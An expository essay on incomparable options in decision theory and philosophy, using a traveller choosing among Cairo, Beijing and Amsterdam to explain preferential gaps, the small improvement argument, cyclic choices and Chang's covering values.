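# Incomparable Options as a Cause of Inconsistent Human Preferences

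## What it means to have no preference between two options

Two options are incomparable for a person when she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. For example, a traveller choosing between Cairo, Beijing and Amsterdam for a week's holiday may find that none of them is better than the others, but that they are not equally good. Her preferences then have gaps. Philosophers disagree about whether people have such gaps, and most economic models leave them out because economists usually describe a person by a single ranking of everything she might choose. Gaps could explain some inconsistent choices. If the traveller picks Cairo over Amsterdam in March and Amsterdam over Cairo in April, she may have changed her mind, made a mistake or held contradictory preferences, or she may never have had a preference between the two.

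### Preferences as a ranking

A preference is a person's comparison of two things by how good she takes them to be, so "I like Cairo better than Amsterdam" expresses a preference but "I like Cairo" does not. It can be hard to specify exactly what she is comparing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that whether a person prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm or to build a shelter, and that a person who prefers a dog to a cat might still want both. Philosophers often avoid these difficulties by treating the options as whole states of the world, no two of which can occur together. "Cairo" is then short for the state in which the traveller spends her week in Cairo, including the flight, the heat, the money she has left and everything else that comes with it.

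Decision theorists build their account of preference from one relation, "at least as good as", usually written ≽. For any two options there are two questions to put to the traveller, and Rubinstein, in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, introduces the subject with an imaginary questionnaire of this form. Since each question takes a yes or a no, there are four possible results:

| Is Cairo at least as good as Amsterdam? | Is Amsterdam at least as good as Cairo? | Verdict |
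|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Cairo is better: she prefers it |
| No | Yes | Cairo is worse: she prefers Amsterdam |
| Yes | Yes | The two are equal: she is indifferent |
| No | No | The two are incomparable |

Indifference is stricter than the everyday word suggests. An indifferent person judges the two options exactly equally good, so any improvement to one, however small, makes them prefer it. The last row of the table is a preferential gap, where a person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. The small improvement argument tests for such gaps by checking whether a slight improvement settles the choice. Some philosophers think that a pair in that row may still stand in a fourth positive relation, besides better, worse and equally good, which Ruth Chang calls parity. "Incomparable" here includes those pairs.

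Economists usually impose two requirements on the answers. Completeness requires that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent, so no answer may fall in the last row. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for options between which the person is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem that when there are finitely many options, a person's preferences have a utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive.

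One half of the theorem is easy. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so preferences that match a set of numbers must also be complete and transitive. For the other half, Rubinstein gives a simple procedure. It assigns the number 1 to an option at the bottom, meaning one that every option is at least as good as, and to anything tied with it. It then sets these aside, assigns 2 to the bottom of what remains, and continues until nothing is left. This works only if there is always a bottom, which completeness and transitivity ensure. If Beijing joins a group with Amsterdam at the bottom, then by completeness one of the two cities is at least as good as the other. If Beijing is at least as good as Amsterdam, Amsterdam stays at the bottom. If Amsterdam is at least as good as Beijing, then by transitivity so is everything else in the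 group, and Beijing is the new bottom.

Now suppose Cairo and Amsterdam are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Neither can then be ranked lowest, so the procedure cannot start. Choosing different numbers would not help. If Cairo gets a 5, Amsterdam must get more than 5, less than 5 or exactly 5, which would mean that the traveller considers it better, worse or equally good. The traveller holds none of these views.

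Whether completeness is a reasonable requirement depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, or with dispositions to choose. On that view gaps are impossible almost by definition, because the traveller will end up somewhere, even if only at home, and that counts as what she preferred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains a choice, and a person can lack a judgement about a pair of options. Many of them add that rationality constrains only the judgements a person actually holds and does not oblige her to form one about every pair. From here on, "preference" means a judgement, if only because the choice-based view rules out gaps before any case is examined.

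Gaps in a person's preferences also differ in how she might close them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes some gaps that she could close in only one way, typically because she already has a full ranking but has yet to discover it by reflecting or learning more. She could close others in several ways, and it is undetermined which. She may be unable to close still others at all; the entry gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. A sceptic about incomparability will want to say that people can close apparent gaps in exactly one way, and so these are only gaps in people's knowledge of their own preferences.

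### No common measure

Many writers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports no consensus on either word. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends a usage worth adopting because it separates two claims of very different strength. Two values are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement, so nobody can say that fairness is 20 units more valuable than pleasure, or three times as valuable. Two options are incomparable when no ranking holds between them.

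Two options can be ranked even if no common unit measures their value. Chang traces the idea of incommensurability to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of a square's diagonal in terms of its side, although the diagonal is clearly longer. Similarly, a person may be sure that oatmeal makes a better breakfast than cereal and have no idea how much better. The utility theorem also requires only a ranking. Its numbers represent only an order (1, 2, 3 would do as well as 1, 50, 51), so a traveller who ranks the three cities has a utility function even if she finds it absurd to ask how many times better Cairo is than Amsterdam. She lacks one only if there is a pair she cannot rank.

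Chang also holds that every comparison is a comparison in some respect. Two paintings can be incomparable in beauty even though one has a higher market value. The traveller can easily rank her three cities by air fare, but has trouble ranking them as holidays.

### Mixed feelings

Part of that trouble may be that she has mixed feelings about each city, but mixed feelings are not the same as a gap in her preferences. Psychologists call mixed feelings ambivalence, which means having favourable and unfavourable attitudes to the same option at once. *Mixed feelings* (Schneider and Schwarz, 2017) gives the example of a pecan pie, which a person may like very much for its taste and dislike very much for its calories.

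Ambivalence is easy to confuse with having no feelings either way. On a single scale from "very bad" to "very good", a person who is torn about the pie may tick the midpoint to reflect both sides, and so may someone who does not care about pie. Psychologists therefore ask for a positive rating P and a negative rating N separately and combine them into an ambivalence score, for instance with the formula (P + N)/2 − |P − N|. The first term measures how strong the feelings are overall, and the second measures how one-sided they are. With invented ratings on scales from 0 to 6, a pie rated 5 on both scores 5, a paper napkin rated 0 on both scores 0, and a ripe peach rated 5 for positive and 0 for negative scores −2.5. Ambivalence also differs from uncertainty. Schneider and Schwarz note that a person can hold both evaluations with great confidence, and according to the research summarised in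 *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions*, people with evaluations on both sides do not always feel conflicted about them.

Ambivalence concerns one option at a time, whereas incomparability is a relation between two, and neither guarantees the other. The traveller may long for the museums of Cairo and dread the heat, and she may like the museums of Amsterdam a little less and dread the crowds there just as much as the heat. She is then ambivalent about both cities but still prefers Cairo, since its attractions are better and its drawbacks are no worse. Cairo and Beijing, on the other hand, might both delight her without reservation, yet she might neither prefer one nor think them equally good. Mixed feelings can still contribute to incomparability when the attractions of one place are hard to weigh against the drawbacks of another.

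Bob Jacobs describes a harder case in *A paraconsistent logic to deal with inconsistent preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He wants to have a painting in his office and, at the same time, wants not to have one. He takes "I want the painting" to mean "I prefer having the painting to not having it", which compares two states of the world, and he believes he holds both this preference and its opposite. He also accepts the rule that anyone who prefers not having the painting does not prefer having it. (Logicians call this the asymmetry of preference and usually treat it as part of what the word means.) It follows that Jacobs both prefers and does not prefer having the painting, which is a logical contradiction.

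In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and Jacobs illustrates this with a deliberately absurd example. He prefers having the painting, so at least one of these is true: he prefers having the painting, or he prefers killing a puppy. But he also does not prefer having the painting, so he prefers killing a puppy. To block this conclusion, Jacobs rejects the rule used in the last step, that q follows from "p or q" and "not p". He thinks the rule is reliable when a person's preferences are consistent but invalid in general.

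Jacobs probably does not need to posit two opposed preferences to explain wanting both to hang the painting and to leave the wall bare. A commenter objected that preferences change with time and circumstances, so he might have the two wants at different moments. Jacobs replied that he has felt both at the same moment, especially in matters of taste. That is a fair answer to the commenter, but it does not establish two opposed preferences, because an ambivalent person would report the same experience. The claim also conflicts with a footnote in which Jacobs takes "I prefer X to Y" to mean that, if he had to choose between them, he would certainly choose X. By that definition, he would be certain to hang the painting and also certain to leave the wall bare. More probably, he has strong feelings on both sides and, on balance, either one preference or none.

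If someone who says he prefers x to y and also y to x in fact has no preference between them, his condition is nearly the opposite of the one he describes, which is having two preferences where he can consistently have at most one. In another version of his questionnaire, Rubinstein allows only the answers "I prefer x", "I prefer y" and "I am indifferent", and he lists "They are incomparable" and "I prefer both x over y and y over x" as separate illegal answers. But he classifies both as a lack of ability to compare, which groups people who have too many preferences with people who have too few.

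### Missing preferences, cyclic preferences and inconsistent choices

Preferences can also be inconsistent even when no two of them contradict each other. For example, a traveller has cyclic preferences if she prefers Cairo to Beijing, Beijing to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cairo. Her preferences are complete, because she has one for every pair of cities, but they violate transitivity. If she instead finds all three cities incomparable, her preferences are incomplete but not inconsistent. They satisfy transitivity because it constrains only chains of preferences, and she has none.

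The same considerations can lead to either condition. Suppose the traveller cares about sights, food and ease of travel, and ranks the cities, from best to worst, as follows:

- sights: Cairo, Beijing, Amsterdam
- food: Beijing, Amsterdam, Cairo
- ease of travel: Amsterdam, Cairo, Beijing

Suppose someone compares three cities on three counts. Cairo beats Beijing on two of them, Beijing beats Amsterdam on two, and Amsterdam beats Cairo on two. If she prefers whichever city wins on most counts, her preferences form a cycle, as Rubinstein shows with an example of the same structure. If she is more cautious and prefers one city to another only when it wins on every count, she has no preferences among the three.

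A single choice cannot show whether a person has cyclic preferences or no preference at all, and even a series of choices can mislead. A person's choices are inconsistent when no single ranking places every option she picked strictly above the alternatives she had. Someone with cyclic preferences may never choose inconsistently if she never faces the options that would reveal the cycle. The cautious traveller, who has no preference among the three cities, may still choose Cairo over Beijing, Beijing over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cairo. These choices are inconsistent, but none of them goes against a preference of hers. An observer who infers a preference from each choice will wrongly conclude that her preferences are cyclic. *Turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones*, a draft by the blogger niplav on how to repair such preferences, explicitly sets aside the problem of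 detecting which actions come from them.

For the three cities, the first problem is to tell whether a person who hesitates between such options really lacks a ranking of them, or has one hidden by ties, ignorance, vagueness or mixed feelings. The circle of choices just described could come from a traveller with gaps in her ranking. She might instead think the cities are exactly tied and pick at random, or have a full ranking but know too little about the cities, or about herself, to follow it. "Better holiday" may also be too vague to settle cases this close.

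## Cairo, Beijing and Amsterdam with a travel voucher

One way to test whether a traveller is indifferent between two cities is to make one slightly better. Suppose she has read about Cairo, Beijing and Amsterdam and doesn't prefer any of them to another. Her travel agent then offers her a €20 voucher, good for any later booking, if she goes to Cairo. She wants the voucher, so she prefers Cairo with it ("Cairo+") to Cairo without it. But when she compares Cairo+ with Beijing, she still prefers neither.

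*“Incomparable” outcomes*, a post on LessWrong, considers whether a person who prefers neither of two outcomes must be indifferent between them. If she is indifferent, she should be content to flip a coin, and could plan in advance to flip it. She should not regret or doubt her decision before she has seen how it turns out, and even a tiny bonus added to one outcome should make her choose it. People who face hard choices often fail all of these tests, and philosophers have built an argument on the bonus test.

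### Why she was not indifferent

The example stipulates three facts about the traveller:

1. She prefers neither Cairo nor Beijing to the other.
2. She prefers Cairo+ to Cairo.
3. She does not prefer Cairo+ to Beijing.

The argument supposes that she is indifferent between Cairo and Beijing and derives a contradiction:

4. If she is indifferent, she judges Cairo at least as good as Beijing and Beijing at least as good as Cairo.
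5. By fact 2, Cairo+ is at least as good as Cairo. Since Cairo is at least as good as Beijing, transitivity makes Cairo+ at least as good as Beijing.
6. Beijing cannot also be at least as good as Cairo+. If it were, then, since Cairo is at least as good as Beijing, transitivity would make Cairo at least as good as Cairo+, which contradicts fact 2.
7. By steps 5 and 6 she prefers Cairo+ to Beijing, which contradicts fact 3.
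8. So she is not indifferent between Cairo and Beijing. By fact 1 she does not prefer either, so they are incomparable for her.

She cannot prefer Beijing to Cairo+, because she would then also prefer it to plain Cairo. She cannot be indifferent between Beijing and Cairo+ either, because she would then prefer Beijing to plain Cairo, just as she prefers Cairo+ to plain Cairo. So Cairo+ and Beijing are incomparable too.

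The €20 figure is arbitrary. Perhaps she would be just as unable to choose with a €100 voucher for Cairo, and would pick Cairo only if the voucher were worth €500. An indifferent traveller has no such range of amounts. If a €100 voucher made Cairo and Beijing equally good for her, she would pick Cairo at €101 and Beijing at €99.

A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that mathematics has exact examples of this structure. In John Conway's theory of two-player games, one compares games A and B by combining A with a copy of B in which the players have swapped roles. If whoever moves second always wins the combined game, A and B are equal, and the slightest advantage given to either player makes that player the winner. If whoever moves first always wins, A and B are incomparable, and there may be a range of handicaps that leave the first mover winning. The handicap corresponds to the voucher.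 The example does not prove that people's preferences work this way, but it shows that an improvement can fail to settle a comparison without any incoherence.

Philosophers call the derivation above the small improvement argument. Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, credits it to Ronald de Sousa, who presented it in 1974. De Sousa described a woman who is undecided between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she were indifferent between her virtue and the smaller sum, she would have to prefer the larger sum to her virtue. She does not, so de Sousa concluded that the alternatives were incomparable. Joseph Raz (1986) and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1988) also gave versions of the argument. According to Boot, Raz called the pattern behind it the "failure of transitivity". The idea of adding a small bonus to test for indifference goes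 back at least to Leonard Savage's 1954 work on decision theory.

Raz's phrase points to a weakness in the argument, which depends on transitivity. Raleigh complains that the argument's defenders have said very little to justify that assumption. He shows that one can reverse the argument by keeping the three facts about the traveller but assuming completeness instead of transitivity. Since she prefers neither Cairo nor Beijing to the other, completeness makes her indifferent between them. But she prefers Cairo+ to Cairo and does not prefer it to Beijing, so transitivity fails. The three facts are inconsistent with completeness and transitivity taken together, and Raleigh thinks they give no reason to drop one rather than the other.

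Some versions of the argument do not mention transitivity. Chang's version relies on the principle that equally good things can replace each other in any comparison. Messerli and Reuter make the same substitution and treat it as purely logical. Raleigh correctly replies that "equally good" does not mean "identical", so the substitution needs a separate principle, and that this principle already entails the disputed kind of transitivity.

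The strength of the reversal depends on what indifference means. If it means only that the traveller would take either city without complaint, it could easily fail to be transitive. She might take either of Cairo and Beijing, and either of Beijing and Cairo+, and still insist on the voucher when choosing between Cairo and Cairo+. But suppose indifference is strict, so that Cairo is exactly as good as Beijing. If Cairo+ is better than Cairo, it is hard to see how it could fail to be better than Beijing. So for strict indifference the original argument seems stronger than its reversal. Someone who wants to keep completeness would do better to dispute the facts. They could hold that the traveller does not know her own preferences, or that the voucher fails to settle the matter only because "better holiday" is vague. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, thinks the argument cannot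 exclude this last possibility.

### From a gap to a cycle of choices

The traveller still has to go somewhere. On Monday the agent offers her Cairo or Beijing, and she picks Cairo. The agency loses the booking and on Thursday offers her the same two trips, this time with the voucher added to the Cairo trip. She picks Beijing.

An observer who reads every choice as a preference will conclude that she prefers Cairo to Beijing and Beijing to Cairo+. He also knows that she prefers Cairo+ to Cairo, as almost anyone would. These three preferences form a cycle. No utility function fits them, because Cairo+ would need a higher utility than itself.

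In fact she has only one strict preference among the three options, for Cairo+ over Cairo, and one preference cannot form a cycle. She has not chosen against it either, because the agent never offered her both at once. The observer's mistake was to add two preferences that she does not have. (If she had been holding a ticket and trading it, choices like these could have cost her something, but that is a further problem.)

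Strict indifference would not have led to this result. An indifferent traveller might also have picked Cairo on Monday, perhaps by flipping a coin. But on Thursday she would have taken Cairo+, because by the derivation above she would have preferred it to Beijing.

Whether a gap in her preferences leads to inconsistent choices depends on how she chooses when she has no preference. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, a LessWrong post, mentions taking the default and picking at random. Defaults can produce the cycle without any randomness. If the agent had pencilled in Cairo on Monday and Beijing on Thursday, and she left the form as it was, she would make the choices described. Some other habits never produce a cycle. If she chooses alphabetically whenever she has no preference, she will choose as if she ranked Amsterdam first, then Beijing, then Cairo+, then Cairo.

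Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *A Theory of Vague Expected Utility*, propose a general theory of choice between lotteries. It has the same two parts, a rational but incomplete ranking and heuristics, which they claim can together explain every cyclical pattern of choice. That is a strength if people do choose in this way, but it also means that observing a cycle could never count against the theory.

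### How often coins produce a cycle

If she flips a fair coin whenever she has no preference, her choices among Cairo, Cairo+ and Beijing have a 25% chance of forming a cycle. She flips twice, once for each pair that includes Beijing, so there are four equally likely results. Her choices form a cycle only if she picks Cairo over Beijing and Beijing over Cairo+.

For the three cities without a voucher she needs three flips, and there are eight equally likely patterns:

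| Cairo or Beijing? | Beijing or Amsterdam? | Amsterdam or Cairo? | What the choices look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | Beijing | Cairo | Ranking: Cairo, Beijing, Amsterdam |
| Cairo | Amsterdam | Cairo | Ranking: Cairo, Amsterdam, Beijing |
| Beijing | Beijing | Cairo | Ranking: Beijing, Cairo, Amsterdam |
| Beijing | Beijing | Amsterdam | Ranking: Beijing, Amsterdam, Cairo |
| Cairo | Amsterdam | Amsterdam | Ranking: Amsterdam, Cairo, Beijing |
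| Beijing | Amsterdam | Amsterdam | Ranking: Amsterdam, Beijing, Cairo |
| Cairo | Beijing | Amsterdam | Cycle |
| Beijing | Amsterdam | Cairo | Cycle |

Two of the eight patterns are cycles, which is again 25%. In the other six, someone with no preferences among the cities looks as if she had a full ranking of them.

More options make cycles much more common. With four cities there are six pairs and 64 patterns, of which only 24 match a ranking, so 62.5% contain a cycle. With five cities, about 88% do. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) note in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* that the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of options grows.

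They also give the formula for coins that are not fair. Let p be the chance that she picks Cairo over Beijing, q the chance that she picks Beijing over Amsterdam, and r the chance that she picks Amsterdam over Cairo. If the three choices are independent, the chance of a cycle is

pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r),

where each term is the chance of a cycle in one direction. Setting all three to 1/2 gives 1/8 + 1/8, or 25%.

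People are more likely to be swayed by whatever consideration is on their minds than to flip coins. The traveller's three criteria, sights, food and ease of travel, each put a different city first. Suppose that each time she chooses between two cities, one of these criteria comes to mind at random and decides her choice. Cairo beats Beijing on two of the three criteria, so p is 2/3, and q and r are 2/3 for the same reason. The chance of a cycle is then 8/27 + 1/27, or one in three. Rubinstein and Segal use three orderings of this form to prove that no other way of drawing a ranking at random for each pair makes cycles more likely.

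Most of their paper is about a different procedure, in which a person compares two uncertain things by sampling each of them once. The traveller might imagine one day in each city, choose the city with the better day, and imagine new days for the next comparison. Suppose a day in Amsterdam is always worth 2. A day in Beijing is worth 4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1, and a day in Cairo is worth 3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. All three cities average 2. But Amsterdam beats Beijing two times in three, Beijing beats Cairo five times in nine, and Cairo beats Amsterdam two times in three, so her choices form a cycle with probability 8/27, or about 30%. Rubinstein and Segal prove that this is the highest probability of a cycle the procedure can produce with three options.

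### A cycle in the preferences themselves

The traveller who prefers whichever city wins on most of the three criteria really has cyclic preferences. She considers all three criteria instead of acting on whichever one comes to mind, and her judgements form a cycle even if she never chooses anything.

This is Condorcet's paradox, in which a group that votes on its options pair by pair can end up with a cycle even though every voter has a consistent ranking. Here one person's criteria take the place of the voters. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, gives the example of someone who compares three universities by research, teaching and outside impact, and he traces the point to a 1954 paper by Kenneth May. Nurmi thinks such a cycle makes sense if the criteria are about equally important.

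Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, uses the same mechanism to show that a cycle does not require anyone to value an option differently depending on what she compares it with. Each city can keep fixed scores throughout. With invented scores:

| | Sights | Food | Ease of travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 10 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| Beijing | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Amsterdam | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 |

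A traveller who adds up the scores gets a ranking with Cairo well ahead. One who counts criteria gets the cycle, and prefers Amsterdam to Cairo because it wins by one point each on food and travel, although it loses by eight on sights. Muñoz uses majority rule only as an illustration. He thinks it is an implausible way to judge what is better overall, because it ignores how much better one option is in each respect. The traveller who counts criteria has a partial defence, because adding requires a common unit for sights, food and convenience. If she has no such unit, "eight points worse" means nothing to her, and she has only the three orderings. But the cautious rule also needs only the three orderings, and it leaves her with gaps instead of a cycle.

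In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) defends a cycle that does take the size of differences into account. Fred can have a slice of pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca (a veal dish) for $6. He prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti, because each tastes better to him than the cheaper dish and an extra $2 hardly matters. An extra $4 does matter, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. In Baumann's numbers, each step up gains 0.3 in taste and loses 0.001 in money, while going back from saltimbocca to pizza loses 0.6 in taste and gains 0.799 in money.

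These numbers implausibly make $4 count for 799 times as much as $2, but the example works as long as $2 counts for less than 0.3 and $4 for more than 0.6. $4 therefore has to count for only a little more than twice as much as $2. Baumann argues that Fred is not irrational, because he cares about two things and large differences in one of them matter disproportionately to him. If Fred cared only about taste, Baumann would call the same cycle irrational.

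Others would say that Fred's cycle is one of choices, not preferences. In *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, Sobel distinguishes what a person would choose from a pair of options from how she values them. He argues that choices from pairs can form a cycle even in a rational person, but valuations cannot. If he is right, Fred and the traveller who counts criteria have described how they would choose between two things at a time, but not how good they think each one is.

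Baumann and Nurmi also bear on the small improvement argument, because they offer the independent reason to doubt transitivity that Raleigh asks for. But their reason applies only to people who combine criteria by counting them or who weigh large differences disproportionately. The traveller with the voucher need not do either. She may simply have no view about whether Beijing is better than Cairo.

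The difference between her and the traveller with cyclic preferences matters most when the agent offers several trips at once. If someone with cyclic preferences has to pick one of the three cities, she will prefer another to whichever she picks. Rubinstein and Segal describe such a person as frozen, and think she may revise her preferences to escape. The traveller with gaps does not have this problem. If the agent offers her Cairo, Cairo+ and Beijing together, she has a reason not to take plain Cairo, but she prefers no other option to Cairo+ or Beijing.

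### What an observer can tell from her choices

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, concludes that indifference and incomparability cannot produce different behaviour in one-shot choices. A single choice between Cairo and Beijing therefore doesn't show whether a traveller is indifferent between them or finds them incomparable. The difference appears in sequences of trades, which never leave an agent worse off if she is indifferent between the things she trades, but can if she finds them incomparable.

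Many choices are more informative. Suppose the observer could put the three pairs of cities to her again and again, with her preferences staying the same and no choice affecting the next. Different ways of choosing would then leave different records:

| How she chooses | How often she picks Cairo over Beijing | How often the three choices form a cycle | Direction of the cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
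| A fair coin for each pair | Half the time | 25% | Both equally often |
| One criterion at random for each pair | Two times in three | 33% | The same in eight cases out of nine |
| Most criteria win | Always | 100% | Always the same |
| Alphabetical order | Never | 0% | None |

The observer could also use the voucher to test for a tie. If she sometimes picks Cairo over Beijing and sometimes Beijing over Cairo, he might suspect that she values them equally. In that case, she would pick Cairo with the voucher (Cairo+) over Beijing every time. If she still often picks Beijing, he can rule out a tie, provided that she noticed the voucher, wanted it and did not change her mind in between.

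He cannot infer the preferences behind the record, however. The cautious traveller has no preference among the three cities because none beats another on every criterion. When the agent presses her for a decision, she might pick the city that wins on more criteria, simply because she has to go by something. Her choices would then always match those of a traveller who sincerely judges that city to be better. No number of choices between pairs of cities would show whether a traveller has three gaps in her preferences or three preferences that form a cycle.

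Part of the problem is how the observer records choices. *Turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones* represents a person's preferences as a diagram, with an arrow between two options for each preference. A gap is a missing arrow, and a cycle is a loop. If the observer makes the person choose from every pair and draws an arrow for each choice, the diagram can't show any gaps.

Consistent choices are not conclusive evidence of transitive preferences either. The coin-flipper's choices among three cities match a ranking three times out of four, and Rubinstein and Segal warn that a small number of cycles does not prove that people have transitive preferences and make occasional mistakes. People who choose by random sampling, without consulting any preferences, would also produce few cycles. But Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that anyone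 who claims that individuals violate transitivity needs evidence beyond reasonable doubt, and that unambiguous evidence is lacking.

To find out whether the traveller has cyclic preferences or a gap in her preferences, an observer therefore has to ask her to compare the cities, and allow her to answer that she prefers neither and does not think them equally good. If her preferences are cyclic, she should be able to say why Amsterdam is better than Cairo, but if she has a gap, she may be able to say only why she went to Amsterdam.

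## Apples and oranges: what the saying shows

English speakers say "apples and oranges" when they think that someone is comparing things too different to compare. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, list equivalents in other languages: Serbian speakers say it of grandmothers and toads, and Polish speakers of gingerbread and windmills. The saying suggests that the traveller cannot rank Cairo, Beijing and Amsterdam because they are different kinds of holiday. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

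1. Cairo and Amsterdam differ in kind.
2. If two options differ in kind, they share no measure.
3. If two options share no measure, nobody can rank them.
4. So nobody can rank Cairo and Amsterdam.

Steps 2 and 3 are both false as general claims.

### Trading apples for oranges

Apples and oranges have a weight, a sugar content and a price, just as all three cities have an air fare and an average temperature. Someone who believes step 2 will answer that these are not measures of how good the options are. But a person's preferences can supply a measure of that too. Suppose a shopper is always exactly as happy with two apples as with three oranges. She is then indifferent between these bundles:

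- 5 apples and 1 orange
- 3 apples and 4 oranges
- 1 apple and 7 oranges

Economists plot such bundles on a graph, with apples along one axis and oranges along the other, and call the line through them an indifference curve. A utility function that gives 3 points for each apple and 2 for each orange assigns 17 to all three bundles. If the grocer adds an orange to one of them, it scores 19 and she prefers it to the other two. For this shopper an apple is worth one and a half oranges. (Most people want an extra apple less the more apples they already have, so their rate of exchange varies and the curve bends, but they can still rank the bundles.)

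The example shows that people can rank things that differ in kind, but not that they always can. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that anyone who draws an indifference curve has already assumed completeness. A second shopper might have no preference between a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges, and still have none after the grocer adds an orange to one of them. The two original bundles are incomparable for her but tied for the first shopper. Since the fruit is the same, the difference must lie in the shoppers' preferences.

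Step 3 confuses incommensurability with incomparability, since a person can rank two options without a common unit. Chang also describes an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that a comparison can be less precise than an exact measurement but more informative than a bare ranking. A critic may be able to measure the difference between two poets fairly precisely, but the difference between a poet and a historian only within a rough range. If the whole range favours the poet, the critic can still rank the poet higher.

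Options can be incomparable even when they are the same kind of thing. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurability contrasts the long, lazy pleasure of lying in the sun with the sharp pleasure of hearing good news. Even someone who cared only about pleasure might be unable to rank the two, because pleasures differ in quality as well as amount.

### Comparable in what respect?

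In Chang's view, every comparison is made in some respect, which she calls the covering value. For example, *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* notes that apples are worse than oranges at preventing scurvy. Claims of incomparability need a covering value too, so "you can't compare apples and oranges" is incomplete until the speaker says in what respect.

That is a fair criticism of the saying, but it doesn't help the traveller much. She already knew that Amsterdam is cheaper to reach than Beijing. Chang herself warns that if one shared respect were enough to make two things comparable, comparability would be trivial. The traveller needs to compare the cities by how good a holiday each would be, because that is what matters to her choice.

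People who cite such examples may mean that nobody can compare the intrinsic merits of the two things. Chang considers the samurai code of honour and the Protestant work ethic. An economist could compare them by how well they reduce a trade deficit, but that would miss what is admirable about either. Chang replies that the complaint about intrinsic merits is ambiguous. It may mean that no covering value exists for those merits, so the comparison can't begin. She calls this noncomparability, as when someone tries to compare the number four with beauty for tastiness. Or it may mean that a covering value such as "goodness as a moral code" applies to both, but neither code is better, worse or equally good by that standard. The codes are incomparable only in this second case. "Goodness as a holiday" applies to all three cities, so the traveller's trouble isn't noncomparability.

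### Mozart, Michelangelo and a very bad painter

How good a holiday is depends on several things, such as sights, food and ease of travel. A defender of the saying could therefore revise the argument and claim that Cairo and Amsterdam are good in such different ways that nobody can combine these things into one verdict. Chang argues against this, using creativity as an example.

A difference in kind is not enough to make two things incomparable. Chang argues this using Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter who has the same kinds of merit as Michelangelo, including technical skill, but very little of each. If the difference in kind between a composer's merits and a painter's made Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable in creativity, it would make Mozart and Talentlessi incomparable too. But Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi. Chang calls comparing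 Mozart with Talentlessi a nominal-notable comparison, because it sets a "nominal" (very poor) example of one kind against a "notable" (very good) example of another.

The same argument applies to the cities. The traveller would much rather have an ordinary week in Cairo than a week in Amsterdam with every museum on strike, bedbugs in the hotel and constant rain. She can rank these two weeks even though the cities are different kinds of place. So if she cannot rank an ordinary week in one city against an ordinary week in the other, that difference cannot be the only reason.

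One could reply that difference in kind produces incomparability only when neither option is far better overall. Chang expects any exception for nominal-notable comparisons to be ad hoc, but this one has a natural explanation. The traveller may have only a rough range of rates at which she would exchange sights for convenience. A large enough advantage would then settle her choice and a small one would not. This fits her response to the vouchers, since €20 made no difference and €500 would have decided the matter.

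Chang also tries to show that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Her argument uses a series of painters, from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi. Chang argues that a slight improvement cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is comparable with every painter in the series. This looks like the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is a heap. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) discusses this resemblance and argues that no argument of this type is likely to establish parity, the fourth relation that Chang defends.

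Even if the argument from the series works, the traveller still has a gap in her preferences. Chang thinks the two artists are on a par, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. In the broad sense used here, they are still incomparable. Chang's doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), attributes much of the appeal of incomparability to an overly narrow idea of what comparing involves. This dispute is about how to classify the traveller's state of mind, so it gives the traveller no reason to prefer Cairo.

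### No common currency

Walasek and Brown, two psychologists, defend a version of step 2. They argue that people choose by particular covering values, which have no common measure, and that people have no general mental scale, such as utility or happiness, on which they can value everything they might choose.

Walasek and Brown's main example is a university choosing between two job candidates. The first has an h-index of 62 (62 of her papers have at least 62 citations each), and students rate her teaching 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. If the committee cares only about research, it should hire the first, and if it cares only about teaching, the second. If it cares about both, Walasek and Brown think it has no way to tell whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. They hold that no higher value, such as "academic quality", could determine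 how much teaching a point of h-index is worth. They take the term "covering value" from Chang but disagree with her on this point. According to Okapal, Chang thinks that a single comprehensive value resolves each choice.

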